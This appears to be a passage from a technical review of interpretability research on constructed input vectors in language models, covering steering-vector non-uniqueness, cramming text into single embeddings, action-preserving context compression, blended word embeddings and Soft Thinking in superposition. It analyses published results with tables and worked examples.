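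Take a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, with

J = [1 2; 2 4]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The steering vector v = (1, 0) raises the scores by 1 and 2. The vector n = (2, −1) is in the null space, because 2 − 2 = 0 and 4 − 4 = 0. Subtracting half of n from v gives (0, 0.5), which is at right angles to v and also raises the scores by 1 and 2. Subtracting all of n gives (−1, 1), which points more away from v than towards it and again has the same effect.

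Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits. For each trait, they computed v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random vector at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the trait in the model's answers to 100 new prompts. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. In a separate test, they added a vector, this time as long as v, and measured how far the token scores moved.

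| Trait | Cohen's d, Llama | Cohen's d, Qwen | Score shift from added vector, relative to shift from v, Llama | Same, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Politeness | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Truthfulness | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 1.05 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The effect sizes are averages over ten random vectors. With fifty random vectors, three of the ten averages rose above 0.2, to between 0.24 and 0.29. Venkatesh and Kurapath also used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the hidden states varied most, and compared v with it. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the effect sizes stayed at about 0.25 or less.

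### Where the argument is weak

The most doubtful premise is that J has a null space. A matrix with 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns can easily have none, and Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that J could have the full rank of d. In the example above, changing the 4 to 4.01 removes the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank is much lower, but the ranks they report (57 to 63 for Llama, 116 to 139 for Qwen) come from the directions in which hidden states varied over 200 prompts, not from J. A model's output may depend strongly on a direction in which its hidden states seldom vary, as with z in the toy example of the soft prompt that kept "good" as its nearest word. Also, 200 hidden states can't vary in more than 199 directions, so with one state per prompt this method would find a large "null space" in any model of this width. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they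 did not verify that the space they found coincides with the null space of J.

J also differs from prompt to prompt, so v and v + n are equivalent in general only if n is in the null space for every prompt, which is a much stronger condition. GPT-2 provides one clear case where this holds. It subtracts the average of a hidden state's numbers before each step that uses the state, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing on any prompt. The conclusion is therefore strictly true for GPT-2, but this accounts for only one direction out of 768 in the smallest version. Llama and Qwen do not subtract the average.

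The measured score shifts are evidence against a large null space. If the added vectors had been in it, the last two columns of the table would be close to zero. Instead, adding a random vector to v moved Qwen's scores about as much as v itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores more. For Qwen, the shift from adding was 0.67 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing. But replacing v moves the hidden state √2 times as far as adding a vector of the same length at right angles to it, which alone would give a ratio of 0.71. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which is expected if v affects Llama's scores more than a random vector does.

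A weaker version, in which some directions matter little rather than not at all, is more plausible. Bell found that in Mistral-7B about 128 of 4,096 directions accounted for over 99 per cent of the output's sensitivity to small changes, though the exact directions were unstable with only 200 samples. But the other directions can still matter when changes are large. Removing the 128 sensitive directions from a middle-layer state changed the output by only 0.06 nats, while keeping them and removing everything else changed it by several nats, though GPT-2 showed the reverse pattern. A first-order argument does not apply to changes this large, and steering often needs a large change to work. Small differences can also add up during generation, because one different token changes the input for all later ones.

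The classifier results also fit the view that formality corresponds to a single direction. Adding a vector at right angles to that direction would leave formality unchanged, which is roughly what Venkatesh and Kurapath observed. Their first test therefore doesn't show whether formality has one direction or many. The large score shifts suggest that the added vectors changed something other than formality, which a formality classifier would not detect.

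The comparison with PCA is a better test, but two vectors also get similar scores if neither has much effect. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) found clear differences between the same two kinds of vector on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On questions about whether the model would accept correction, the difference of averages reached 90 per cent accuracy and the PCA direction reached 62 per cent. On refusal, they reached 90 and 66 per cent. Im and Li tested different behaviours from the five traits, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, but theirs show that vectors from different methods are not generally interchangeable.

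Vectors that are equivalent on the tested prompts may also differ on other prompts. When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared several sets of prompts, the effect size (Cohen's d) reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to larger variance in the classifier scores, but larger variance should make Cohen's d smaller, because it divides by the standard deviation.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) provides the best support for a modest form of non-uniqueness. Braun used seven types of prompt to compute steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Vectors from different prompt types had clearly different directions but similar overall performance. The direction one finds therefore depends partly on how one words the prompts, though vectors that perform similarly overall may still affect individual inputs differently.

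### Which claims survive

A claim about a vector's effect can be true even if the vector has no unique text or meaning. If adding v at layer 16 makes answers more formal on a certain set of prompts, that remains true no matter how many other vectors do the same. "Makes answers more formal" can accurately describe all of them, and also a vector that no text produces.

The claim that v *is* the model's formality direction is unjustified, because the same evidence would support it for every other vector with that effect. In the two-by-two example, all three vectors are the sum of (0.2, 0.4) and some multiple of n, so the part that affects the output is unique even though the vector is not. But finding that part requires knowing J, which in a real model would vary with the prompt. Adding a criterion can also make v unique. Im and Li prove that the difference of averages is the best single vector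 for moving the hidden states of negative examples onto those of positive ones, measured by average squared distance. This result is about hidden states and is not evidence that the model represents formality by this direction.

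## Stored text and usable meaning in a single vector

Text compression is a useful test case for reading constructed vectors because researchers know from the start what the vector should contain. In *cramming*, they optimise a single input vector until a frozen model can write out a whole passage from it. They can then compare the output with the original passage, whereas an ordinary soft prompt has no known text to compare against. However, knowing the passage is not enough to predict the vector's other effects on the model.

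### How much text fits in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used the recipe of prompt tuning with one passage as the entire training set. For a passage of tokens x₁, …, x_N, they looked for the vector e that minimises

loss(e) = −Σ log P(xᵢ | e, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each passage gets its own vector, which starts as random numbers and is optimised for at most 5,000 steps. For a long passage and a large model, this takes 10 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

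The counting argument for rounded hidden states also limits how much text could fit. With d numbers of b bits each, there can be a separate vector for every sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary V only if

L ≤ d · b / log₂|V|

An embedding in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂(128,256) ≈ 16.97 bits, so the limit is 32,768 / 16.97, or about 1,931 tokens per embedding. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per embedding, so its limit is twice as high, about 3,862 tokens.

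Kuratov and colleagues tested lengths up to 3,072 tokens, with 50 passages from old books at each length. They counted a length as a success if the model got more than 99 per cent of the tokens right. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at lengths up to 1,568 tokens, and the next length they tried was 2,048. They repeated the test with random words and with fan fiction published after October 2024, which the model could not have seen in training.

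| Text | Longest success (tokens) | Extra tokens correct because of the vector | Reduction in cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The first column makes the vector look twice as capacious for books as for random words. But the model can guess many words of a book without any help, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Cross-entropy corrects for this. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, a token with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits, and the cross-entropy of a passage is the sum of these costs. Kuratov and colleagues define a vector's capacity as the number of bits it removes:

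capacity = H(passage) − H(passage | e)

Measured in bits, the three kinds of text differ by only about 7 per cent. If encoding a passage took fewer bits than the model's capacity, the model could reproduce it perfectly. If it took more, the vector still removed about the same number of bits and left the remainder. The number of bits therefore depends mostly on the model, while the number of tokens also depends on how predictable the text is. The vectors are also far from the theoretical limit, since 4,866 bits is about 7 per cent of the 65,536 available.

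Cramming reduces the passage from 1,568 positions in the model's input to one. It doesn't save storage, because a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, more than the passage does as a plain text file.

The capacity also depends on the model that decodes the vector. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. A single vector could hold 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight, and 774 with all 36. Recovering the text therefore takes both the crammed vector and the particular model it was made for.

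### Why 99 per cent accuracy can produce the wrong text

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with *teacher forcing*. When the model predicts token 500, for example, it is given the vector and the correct first 499 tokens, even if it would have written different ones. *Memory Tokens* (2025), another study of single vectors that reproduce a text, uses the same scoring method. In free generation, the model instead continues from its own output, including any errors.

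When Tarasov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.1 per cent with teacher forcing and 0.4 per cent in free generation. An error rate of one per cent is only about 16 errors in a 1,568-token passage, but in all 50 passages the first two tokens were among the errors. In free generation, a model that begins with "In 1850" instead of "The ship left" goes on to write a different text. The early positions are probably hardest because the model has little except the vector to predict from, while at later positions it also has hundreds of correct tokens. Tripling the weight of the first two tokens in the loss reduced errors at the first token to 28 per cent of passages, but the second was still wrong in 96 per cent.

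Another set of runs scored higher under teacher forcing, at 99.96 per cent, but averaged 40 per cent in free generation, with a standard deviation of 49 points. That spread suggests that most passages were reproduced either almost completely or hardly at all.

Tarasov and colleagues therefore build up the passage one token at a time:

1. Optimise the vector until the model predicts the first token correctly.
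2. Add the next token of the passage and continue from the current vector until the model predicts every token correctly.
3. Repeat until the search fails to reach 100 per cent within 1,000 steps for one token or 10,000 steps in total.

With this method, a vector for Llama-3.1-8B held 1,438 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 380. Tokens to which the model assigned lower probability tended to need more steps (rank correlation 0.59), which supports measuring capacity in bits.

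Ordinary free generation recovered only about 68 per cent of the tokens in text that the model predicted perfectly under teacher forcing. In principle it should recover them all, because a model that makes every prediction correctly given the correct text so far never leaves that text. But the search stops as soon as the right token scores barely higher than the runner-up. Software that computes a whole passage at once adds numbers in a different order from software that generates one token at a time, and the rounding differences are enough to reverse a near tie. Generating with the same arithmetic as in training restored most of the lost tokens. Another remedy is to require the right token to win by a clear margin. One version of this gave perfect free generation, but only for passages of about 700 tokens, so roughly half the capacity depended on near ties.

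### Many unrelated vectors for one passage

Cramming the same passage twice generally gives two quite different vectors. Kuratov and colleagues crammed 64-token passages from government reports several times, with different random starting points. The cosine similarity between two vectors for the same passage was almost never above 0.8, and the range of similarities overlapped considerably with the range for vectors from different passages. They also tested points on the straight line between two vectors for the same passage, and the model made errors somewhere along every line. This is an example of the non-uniqueness discussed for steering vectors, but here one can check the output token by token.

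In *Progressive Cramming*, building up a passage gives a vector for each length, and these vectors form a rather flat path. Using PCA, Tarasov and colleagues found that about 30 to 100 directions account for 99 per cent of the variation along a path, in spaces with 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. At first sight, this suggests a simpler structure. If all good vectors lay in such a small subspace, one might learn its directions and read any crammed vector from its coordinates.

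But this flatness is a property of the search path, not of the whole set of good vectors. The path covers few directions because each search starts from the previous solution and moves only as far as it must. To see what lies off the path, Tarasov and colleagues compared runs that started from the same vector but took steps of different sizes. The runs reached equally good solutions, with capacities within 1 or 2 per cent of each other. However, the directions from the starting vector to these solutions were nearly at right angles to each other, with average cosines of only 0.04 to 0.24. The solutions were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the start.

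For the smaller models, a random walk with steps of the same lengths would be about as flat as the real path. For Llama-3.1-8B, the real path was less flat than the random walk (83 directions against 51), so it has some structure of its own, but this does not amount to a common code. The clearest evidence against a common code comes from SmolLM2-1.7B. Tarasov and colleagues trained one 256-dimensional subspace jointly for 50 passages, and vectors within it could hold 742 tokens on average. When they searched the same subspace for vectors for 50 new passages, the average fell to 9 tokens. A dictionary of directions learned from some crammed vectors would therefore be of little use for reading others.

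### Recoverable text and usable information

A text is *recoverable* from a vector if some procedure can reconstruct it. The information in the text is *usable* if the model can answer questions or choose actions using the vector, roughly as it would after reading the text. A compressed file, for example, contains every word of a document, but nobody can answer questions from it without unpacking it first. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) measures recoverability separately, by training a decoder from scratch to reconstruct 512-token passages from compressed vectors. A high score on this test shows that the information is present, but the original model may still be unable to use it.

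Tarasov and colleagues tested usability with multiple-choice questions from HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, and ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions. Guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. For each question, they crammed the opening text into a vector and put the vector in front of that same text. The model therefore had all the information in readable form, and the vector added nothing new. They counted only cases in which the vector reproduced the text perfectly under teacher forcing.

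| Model | HellaSwag, text alone (%) | HellaSwag, vector and text (%) | ARC-Easy, text alone (%) | ARC-Easy, vector and text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 40.8 | 63.5 | 43.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6 | 37.0 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0 | 37.6 | 53.1 | 49.1 |

Llama, which can store the most text in a vector, lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on both tests. Writing out the text before using it would not avoid this loss, because the model's input would then be the vector followed by the text, which is the input it had in these tests.

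The results were worse with the vector in place of the text. SmolLM2 scored 34.6 per cent on HellaSwag, 30.9 per cent on ARC-Easy, and 22.9 per cent on the harder ARC-Challenge, where it did slightly worse than guessing.

The damage comes from what the optimisation put into the vector, and not from a general tendency of strange inputs to confuse the model. Tarasov and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a broad exam for which the model writes its answer after seeing five worked examples. A random vector in the input lowered Llama's accuracy only slightly, from 63.2 to 62.7 per cent. When they crammed the worked examples and left the question as text, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. When they crammed the question as well, it fell to zero, and none of the outputs contained a recognisable answer.

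The zero result shows that the vector does not work as a substitute for the text, but not that the meaning of the text is absent from it. The search optimised the vector only to make the model write out the passage from its first token, so a model that recites the exam question instead of answering it is doing what the vector was optimised for. The results with vector and text together are better evidence of interference, because there the passage is already complete and the model only has to continue it.

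### Where the interference arises

In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each position takes from the positions before it. In certain layers, 20 to 60 per cent of all attention goes to the crammed vector, which might harm the model by drawing attention away from the text.

Tarasov and colleagues tested this with *attention knockout*, which stops other positions from attending to the vector at chosen layers and leaves the rest of the computation intact. They measured how well the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the text and perform on HellaSwag.

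Blocking any one late layer, where the vector attracts most attention, made almost no difference to either result. Blocking one of the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text, but HellaSwag accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Blocking layers cumulatively from the bottom up brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal after the first several layers, whereas blocking them from the top down left it low until the blocking reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same pattern.

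The harm therefore arises in the early layers, and the heavy attention in later layers is a side effect, so attention patterns alone can be a misleading guide to a vector's importance. The model also gets what it needs to reproduce the text in the early layers, so blocking them to remove the interference would also lose the stored passage.

### Vectors trained for use

Cramming might produce hard-to-use vectors because of its objective, rather than because of a general limit on what a vector can convey. Tarasov and colleagues found slight evidence for this by adding a loss term that pulls the model's hidden states towards those it has when it reads the actual text. Vectors trained with and without the term reproduced the text equally well, but when SmolLM2 continued writing beyond it, another language model judged 10 of 16 continuations coherent with the term and 8 of 16 without it.

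Practical compressors are networks trained on many texts so that they can turn any new text into a few vectors without a separate search for each. *When Less is More* (2026) describes the usual training loss as combining a term for reconstructing the text with a term for predicting what follows it. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026) compresses each piece of evidence into a single vector, and adds a loss term that trains the compressor to produce vectors a frozen model can use much like the original evidence. *LatentPress* (2026) also keeps the model frozen and has it answer directly from the vectors, with no reconstruction step.

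Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, provide a direct comparison of the two objectives. They worked with agents that search the web to answer questions, and replaced each set of search results with 128 vectors. Their compressor learns to preserve the agent's next action. The frozen agent gets either the full results or the vectors, and the training reduces the difference between its two probability distributions over what to do next:

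loss = λ₁ · KL(P_full ‖ P_vectors) + λ₂ · CE(recorded action, P_vectors)

The KL term measures that difference, CE is the cross-entropy for the action the agent took in a recorded run, and the two λs are weights. The comparison is a compressor with the same architecture, trained to reconstruct the search results instead. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions.

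| Agent | Full text | Vectors trained to reconstruct the text | Vectors trained to preserve the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 27.0 | 30.9 | 33.4 |
| GLM | 27.5 | 22.5 | 31.6 |

The vectors trained on actions outperformed the reconstruction vectors in seven of the eight combinations of agent and question set, and the full text in all eight. They probably beat the full text because search results contain a lot of irrelevant material, which the compressor can leave out. The compressor also receives the question and the agent's latest reasoning. Removing these inputs lowered GLM's accuracy on one question set from 23.5 to 18.3 per cent, so part of the advantage comes from selecting what matters for a particular question.

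With Qwen, the vectors in the middle column, which were trained only to reconstruct the text, did better on average than the text itself. This complicates the conclusion that Tarasov and colleagues draw from cramming, because it shows that a reconstruction objective doesn't always make vectors unusable. These compressors differ from cramming in two ways that could explain the result. They use 128 vectors instead of one, and a single network has to produce the vectors for all texts, which may prevent the arbitrary solutions that a separate search can find for each passage. No experiment here distinguishes between the two explanations.

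Vectors that work well are not necessarily easier to read. Liu and colleagues train their compressor to keep only what affects the agent's next action, so a faithful description of its vectors may not resemble the search results. An auditor who reconstructed a few sentences from the vectors could not assume that the agent had acted on those sentences.

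## What a blend of word embeddings means to a model

Someone who blends word embeddings knows which words went in and with what weights, but may not know how the model uses the result. Suppose a model receives a blend of 0.6 "cats" and 0.4 "dogs" in place of a noun. It might treat the vector as an intermediate concept, some animal between the two. It might represent both words at once and work out what follows from each. Or it might treat the vector as "cats" plus some noise. A faithful description of the blend would be different in each case.

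### Between apples and bananas

The best evidence for intermediate concepts comes from Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*. They took points on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and put them into sentences where the fruit's name would go. When they asked Llama-3-8B whether the blend was red, its answer changed smoothly from yes to no along the line, but it said the blend was a fruit at every point. It also said that blends of "cats" and "dogs" were always animals, while its answer on whether they meowed depended on the position along the line.

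In the most striking result, the most common colour between the apple end and the banana end became "green" in Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral, and partly in Gemma 2. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. However, a model that simply averaged its answers for the two words could also produce "green". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives "red" 55 per cent and "green" 40 per cent for apples, and "yellow" 60 per cent and "green" 35 per cent for bananas. The averages are 37.5 per cent for green, 30 for yellow and 27.5 for red, so green is the most likely answer for the blend even though it is not the top answer for either fruit.

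Marro and colleagues also checked that the midpoint was not the embedding of a third word, such as "pears". When they asked the models to repeat the word, the models gave much probability only to tokens related to apples and bananas. This rules out a third word, but it isn't evidence for a new concept, since a model that held both words would respond the same way.

They also blended logical operators, for example AND with OR, and OR with NOR. The blends behaved like "fuzzy" operators, with truth values between true and false. The models often got the ordinary operators wrong too, so this result is weaker evidence.

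A stricter test compares the model's answers for the blend with its answers for the two original words. If the model only averaged its predictions for the two words, the probability of "yes" for the blend would always lie between the probabilities for those words. Marro and colleagues wrote yes/no questions about 50 pairs of objects and moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. In 21 per cent of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" fell outside this range by at least 0.05. The share was 10 per cent for Gemma 2 and 32 per cent for Llama 3. Averaging can't explain these cases. The model might represent the blend as an intermediate concept, or it might just respond erratically to a vector unlike any in training.

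The same data show how abruptly the answers change. Marro and colleagues divided the steepest slope along each line by the total change in the answer. A steady change would give a value of 1 if the line has length 1, but the average was 6.2. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve with this slope, centred on the midpoint, giving a word a weight of 0.6 would already produce about 92 per cent of the change. This figure is rough because the average includes questions whose answers barely change, where small fluctuations look steep. Still, it suggests that blends have in-between effects only within a fairly narrow range of weights, and that one word largely determines the answer outside that range.

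### Averaging shortens the vector

A blend is usually shorter than the embeddings that went into it. Take k embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, and give each a weight of 1/k. The squared length of the average is the sum of k terms of 1/k², so

‖e‖² = k · (1/k²) = 1/k, and ‖e‖ = 1/√k

The cosine similarity between the blend and each of its ingredients is also 1/√k. The distances follow from Pythagoras's theorem.

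| Words in the blend | Length of the blend | Distance to each ingredient | Distance to an unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

A blend's length is its distance from the origin, so a blend of three or more unrelated words is closer to the origin than to any of those words. The short embeddings that Quemy found are also near the origin, so they can mislead nearest-word projection here too, unless it uses cosine similarity. Blends of related words are longer, because their embeddings point partly the same way. For two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3, the average has a length of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for unrelated words.

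The model may be less sensitive to length than these distances suggest. Models such as Llama rescale each vector to a standard length before every step that uses it, so the first layer responds mainly to the vector's direction. But each layer adds its result to the unscaled vector, and these additions more easily outweigh a short vector than a long one.

### Soft Thinking, step by step

The idea that a model can hold several words at once is the motivation for Soft Thinking, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, introduced as a way to reason without committing to one token at a time. It works like this:

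1. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. The method keeps only the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, keeping 15 tokens worked best.
3. It averages the embeddings of these tokens, with the probabilities as weights, and feeds the result to the model as its next input.
4. When the most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the model switches back to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

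Zhang and colleagues justify the method with an approximation. Let x be the question, y an answer and t the first reasoning token. To find the total probability of y, one would have to try every possible t:

P(y | x) = Σ P(t | x) · P(y | x, t)

The number of paths multiplies with every further token, so nobody can compute this sum for a long solution. Soft Thinking replaces the sum with a single run on the average token:

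P(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, Σ P(t | x) · t)

The two sides are equal if the model's output is a linear function of its input. Suppose "add" leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and "subtract" 10 per cent of the time, and the blend weights them 0.6 and 0.4. The exact sum is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A model that treated the blend as "add" alone would give 0.9. The steep slopes that Marro and colleagues measured suggest that real models are far from linear between two words.

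Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that blends are off-distribution, because the model never saw any in training, and that long stretches of them can make it repeat itself until it runs out of space. To prevent this, they added a rule called Cold Stop. It tracks the entropy of the model's probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. When the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of steps, the rule ends the reasoning.

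On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, blends beat ordinary reasoning only when combined with the Cold Stop rule. QwQ-32B scored 76.9 per cent with ordinary reasoning, 73.3 per cent with blends alone and 83.3 per cent with blends and Cold Stop. Zhang and colleagues reported the best results among the stopping settings they tried, which tends to overstate a method's benefit. Across four maths and science benchmarks, the average gain for QwQ-32B was 2.5 points.

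Other groups did not reproduce the gain. In tests by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, QwQ-32B scored about 76 per cent on AIME 2024 with Soft Thinking and 77.3 per cent with ordinary reasoning. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on eight benchmarks in maths, science and programming. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

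| Model | Text, sampling | Text, greedy | Plain Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Plain Soft Thinking did worse than sampling with all three models. With the DeepSeek model, it was close to greedy decoding, as expected if the model attended only to the most heavily weighted word in each blend.

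### The theory of reasoning in superposition

When a single vector holds several possibilities at once, researchers say they are in superposition. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a transformer could in principle reason with such vectors. The task is to find a route through a network, given a list of one-way links between nodes, a starting node and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable.

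Suppose there are links from a to b, from a to c and from c to d. A model that writes one token per step has to choose between b and c, and if it chooses b, it must go back to reach d. In the construction of Zhu and colleagues, one latent thought can represent both b and c, and the next thought follows the links from both and reaches d. A two-layer transformer needs D latent thoughts, where D is the greatest number of links between any two nodes. In the best known result for written tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning must take that many steps, so the comparison is only between known methods.

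The proof relies on assumptions that ordinary language models do not satisfy:

- All token embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The dot product of a blend with a word's embedding then gives that word's weight exactly, with no interference from the other words. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens, but its 4,096 dimensions have room for at most 4,096 vectors at right angles.
- The vector has separate compartments for its content, for two working buffers and for its position in the text.
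- The thoughts are the model's own outputs, fed back as in Coconut, and not averages of embeddings. The model's weights can therefore shape them for the task.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on the task, and report that it learned to encode several routes in one thought although they trained it only on the best route. This shows that a transformer can learn to reason in superposition, but not that a model trained on ordinary text will do so when it receives a blend.

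### The heaviest word usually decides

Wu and colleagues tested this directly with QwQ-32B. At nearly a million reasoning steps from AIME problems, they compared the model's next prediction when given the full blend with its predictions when given only the heaviest word or only the second heaviest. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and has a fixed maximum for completely different ones. The blend's predictions were mostly almost identical to those from the heaviest word, but often differed from those from the second heaviest by nearly the maximum.

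To see where the model loses the second word, they looked for steps at which the top two words led to quite different continuations. They built blends with a weight of 0.6 on the more probable word and 0.4 on the other, and used the logit lens to see which tokens each layer favoured. For the first two or three layers, the tokens favoured by the blend increasingly overlapped with those favoured by each word alone. After that, the overlap with the first word rose until it was complete, while the overlap with the second fell. So the model seems to process both words briefly.

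This is a strong result, because weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are fairly even. But the model had also rated the word with the larger weight as more probable in that context. That word may have won because of its weight, because it suited the context better, or both. Swapping the weights would separate the two explanations.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by other means. They had QwQ-32B solve maths problems with blends and with ordinary tokens, and applied the logit lens to five of its 64 layers at every fiftieth step. If the model kept several words under consideration, its intermediate predictions should be more uncertain with blends. At each layer, the entropy of those predictions was nearly the same with blends as with ordinary tokens, and it fell to almost zero at the last layer. The paper gives both 5 and 500 as the number of problems used for this comparison, but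 they also ran full problem sets and two other models, with similar results.

Two separately written solutions may differ in content, so the researchers also changed one input at a time. Every 50 steps, they replaced the current blend with its highest-weighted word and left all earlier blends in place. The hidden states produced by the blend and by the single word had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. In the middle layers of QwQ-32B, the predictions differed by only about 0.0001 nats.

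### How much of the similarity is built in

These numbers are less informative than they look, because most of the blends were hardly blends at all. Their weights had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats. A blend of two words has that entropy when one word has a weight of 95.5 per cent and the other 4.5 per cent:

−0.955 ln 0.955 − 0.045 ln 0.045 ≈ 0.18

If the two embeddings have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between this blend and its heavier word is

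0.955 / √(0.955² + 0.045²) ≈ 0.999

The two inputs are therefore almost the same vector before the model computes anything, so an average cosine of 0.996 afterwards does not show that the model discarded the second word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also note that such near-discrete inputs leave little superposition to exploit. The experiment by Wu and colleagues is a much fairer test, because a blend with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67 nats and a cosine of only 0.83 with its heavier word.

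The entropy also varied widely between steps. Its standard deviation was 0.34 nats, almost twice the mean, so a small share of the steps must have had much more even weights. Those are the steps where superposition could matter, but they have little influence on the average. Even at those steps, the alternatives may not be different lines of reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the alternatives at uncertain steps were typically prepositions or punctuation marks, such as two kinds of bracket.

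Entropy at the intermediate layers is also an indirect measure, because it describes how uncertain the model is about the next token rather than how many input words it represents. A model that represented both "big" and "large" could still be quite certain about the next word.

### Evenly weighted blends

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tried to remove the built-in similarity by giving the 3, 10 or 15 most probable tokens equal weights. In the middle layers, the results were still close to those for the most probable token alone. Equal weights don't show which token was most probable, so if the model picks out that token, it must be using the surrounding text.

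They also gave Pythia-1B, a smaller model, equal blends of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy of its predictions again dropped sharply in the last layers. The entropy stayed high in a copy with random weights, and the drop developed gradually during training. They conclude that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to commit to one token. This plausibly explains the output, but a model can make a confident prediction from a mixture of inputs as well as from a single word.

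Blending tokens with equal weights does change what the model does. With equal weights on three tokens, QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, was 94.0 per cent, against 97.1 per cent for ordinary text. Its error rate roughly doubled, and its solutions were about 25 per cent longer. When Zhang and colleagues gave equal weights to the top five tokens, the model's score on AIME 2024 fell to 6.7 per cent.

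If the model turned every blend back into its most probable word, equal weights would do no harm. One explanation is that small differences add up. A MATH500 solution takes over 4,000 tokens, so a blend that changes the next token once in a thousand steps would change about four tokens per solution. The two experiments also used different benchmarks and settings, so the large gap between three and five tokens may not come from the number of tokens alone.

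Equal weights are also a poor test of superposition. At a typical step, the model gives almost all the probability to one token, so an equal blend of five gives 80 per cent of the weight to very unlikely tokens. In the middle of a multiplication, for example, the correct digit would get the same weight as each of four wrong ones. These experiments therefore mostly measure how well the model tolerates noise. A better test would use only steps with several good candidates and weight those candidates equally.

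So describing a blend by its heaviest word is usually accurate for the blends that Soft Thinking produces. It is not reliable for nearly even blends, and the experiments by Marro and colleagues suggest that these can have effects in between those of their component words.

### Superposition in trained models

A model might need training before it can use superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this with Coconut, whose latent thoughts are hidden states fed back into the model rather than blends of word embeddings. They used ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. For example, if every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? Hao and colleagues designed these puzzles to reward exploring several routes at once.

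Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to train four language models, already pretrained on ordinary text, on the puzzles. They then removed the latent thoughts and checked which of the two possible answers each model assigned the higher probability.

| Model | Written reasoning (%) | Coconut (%) | Coconut without its latent thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
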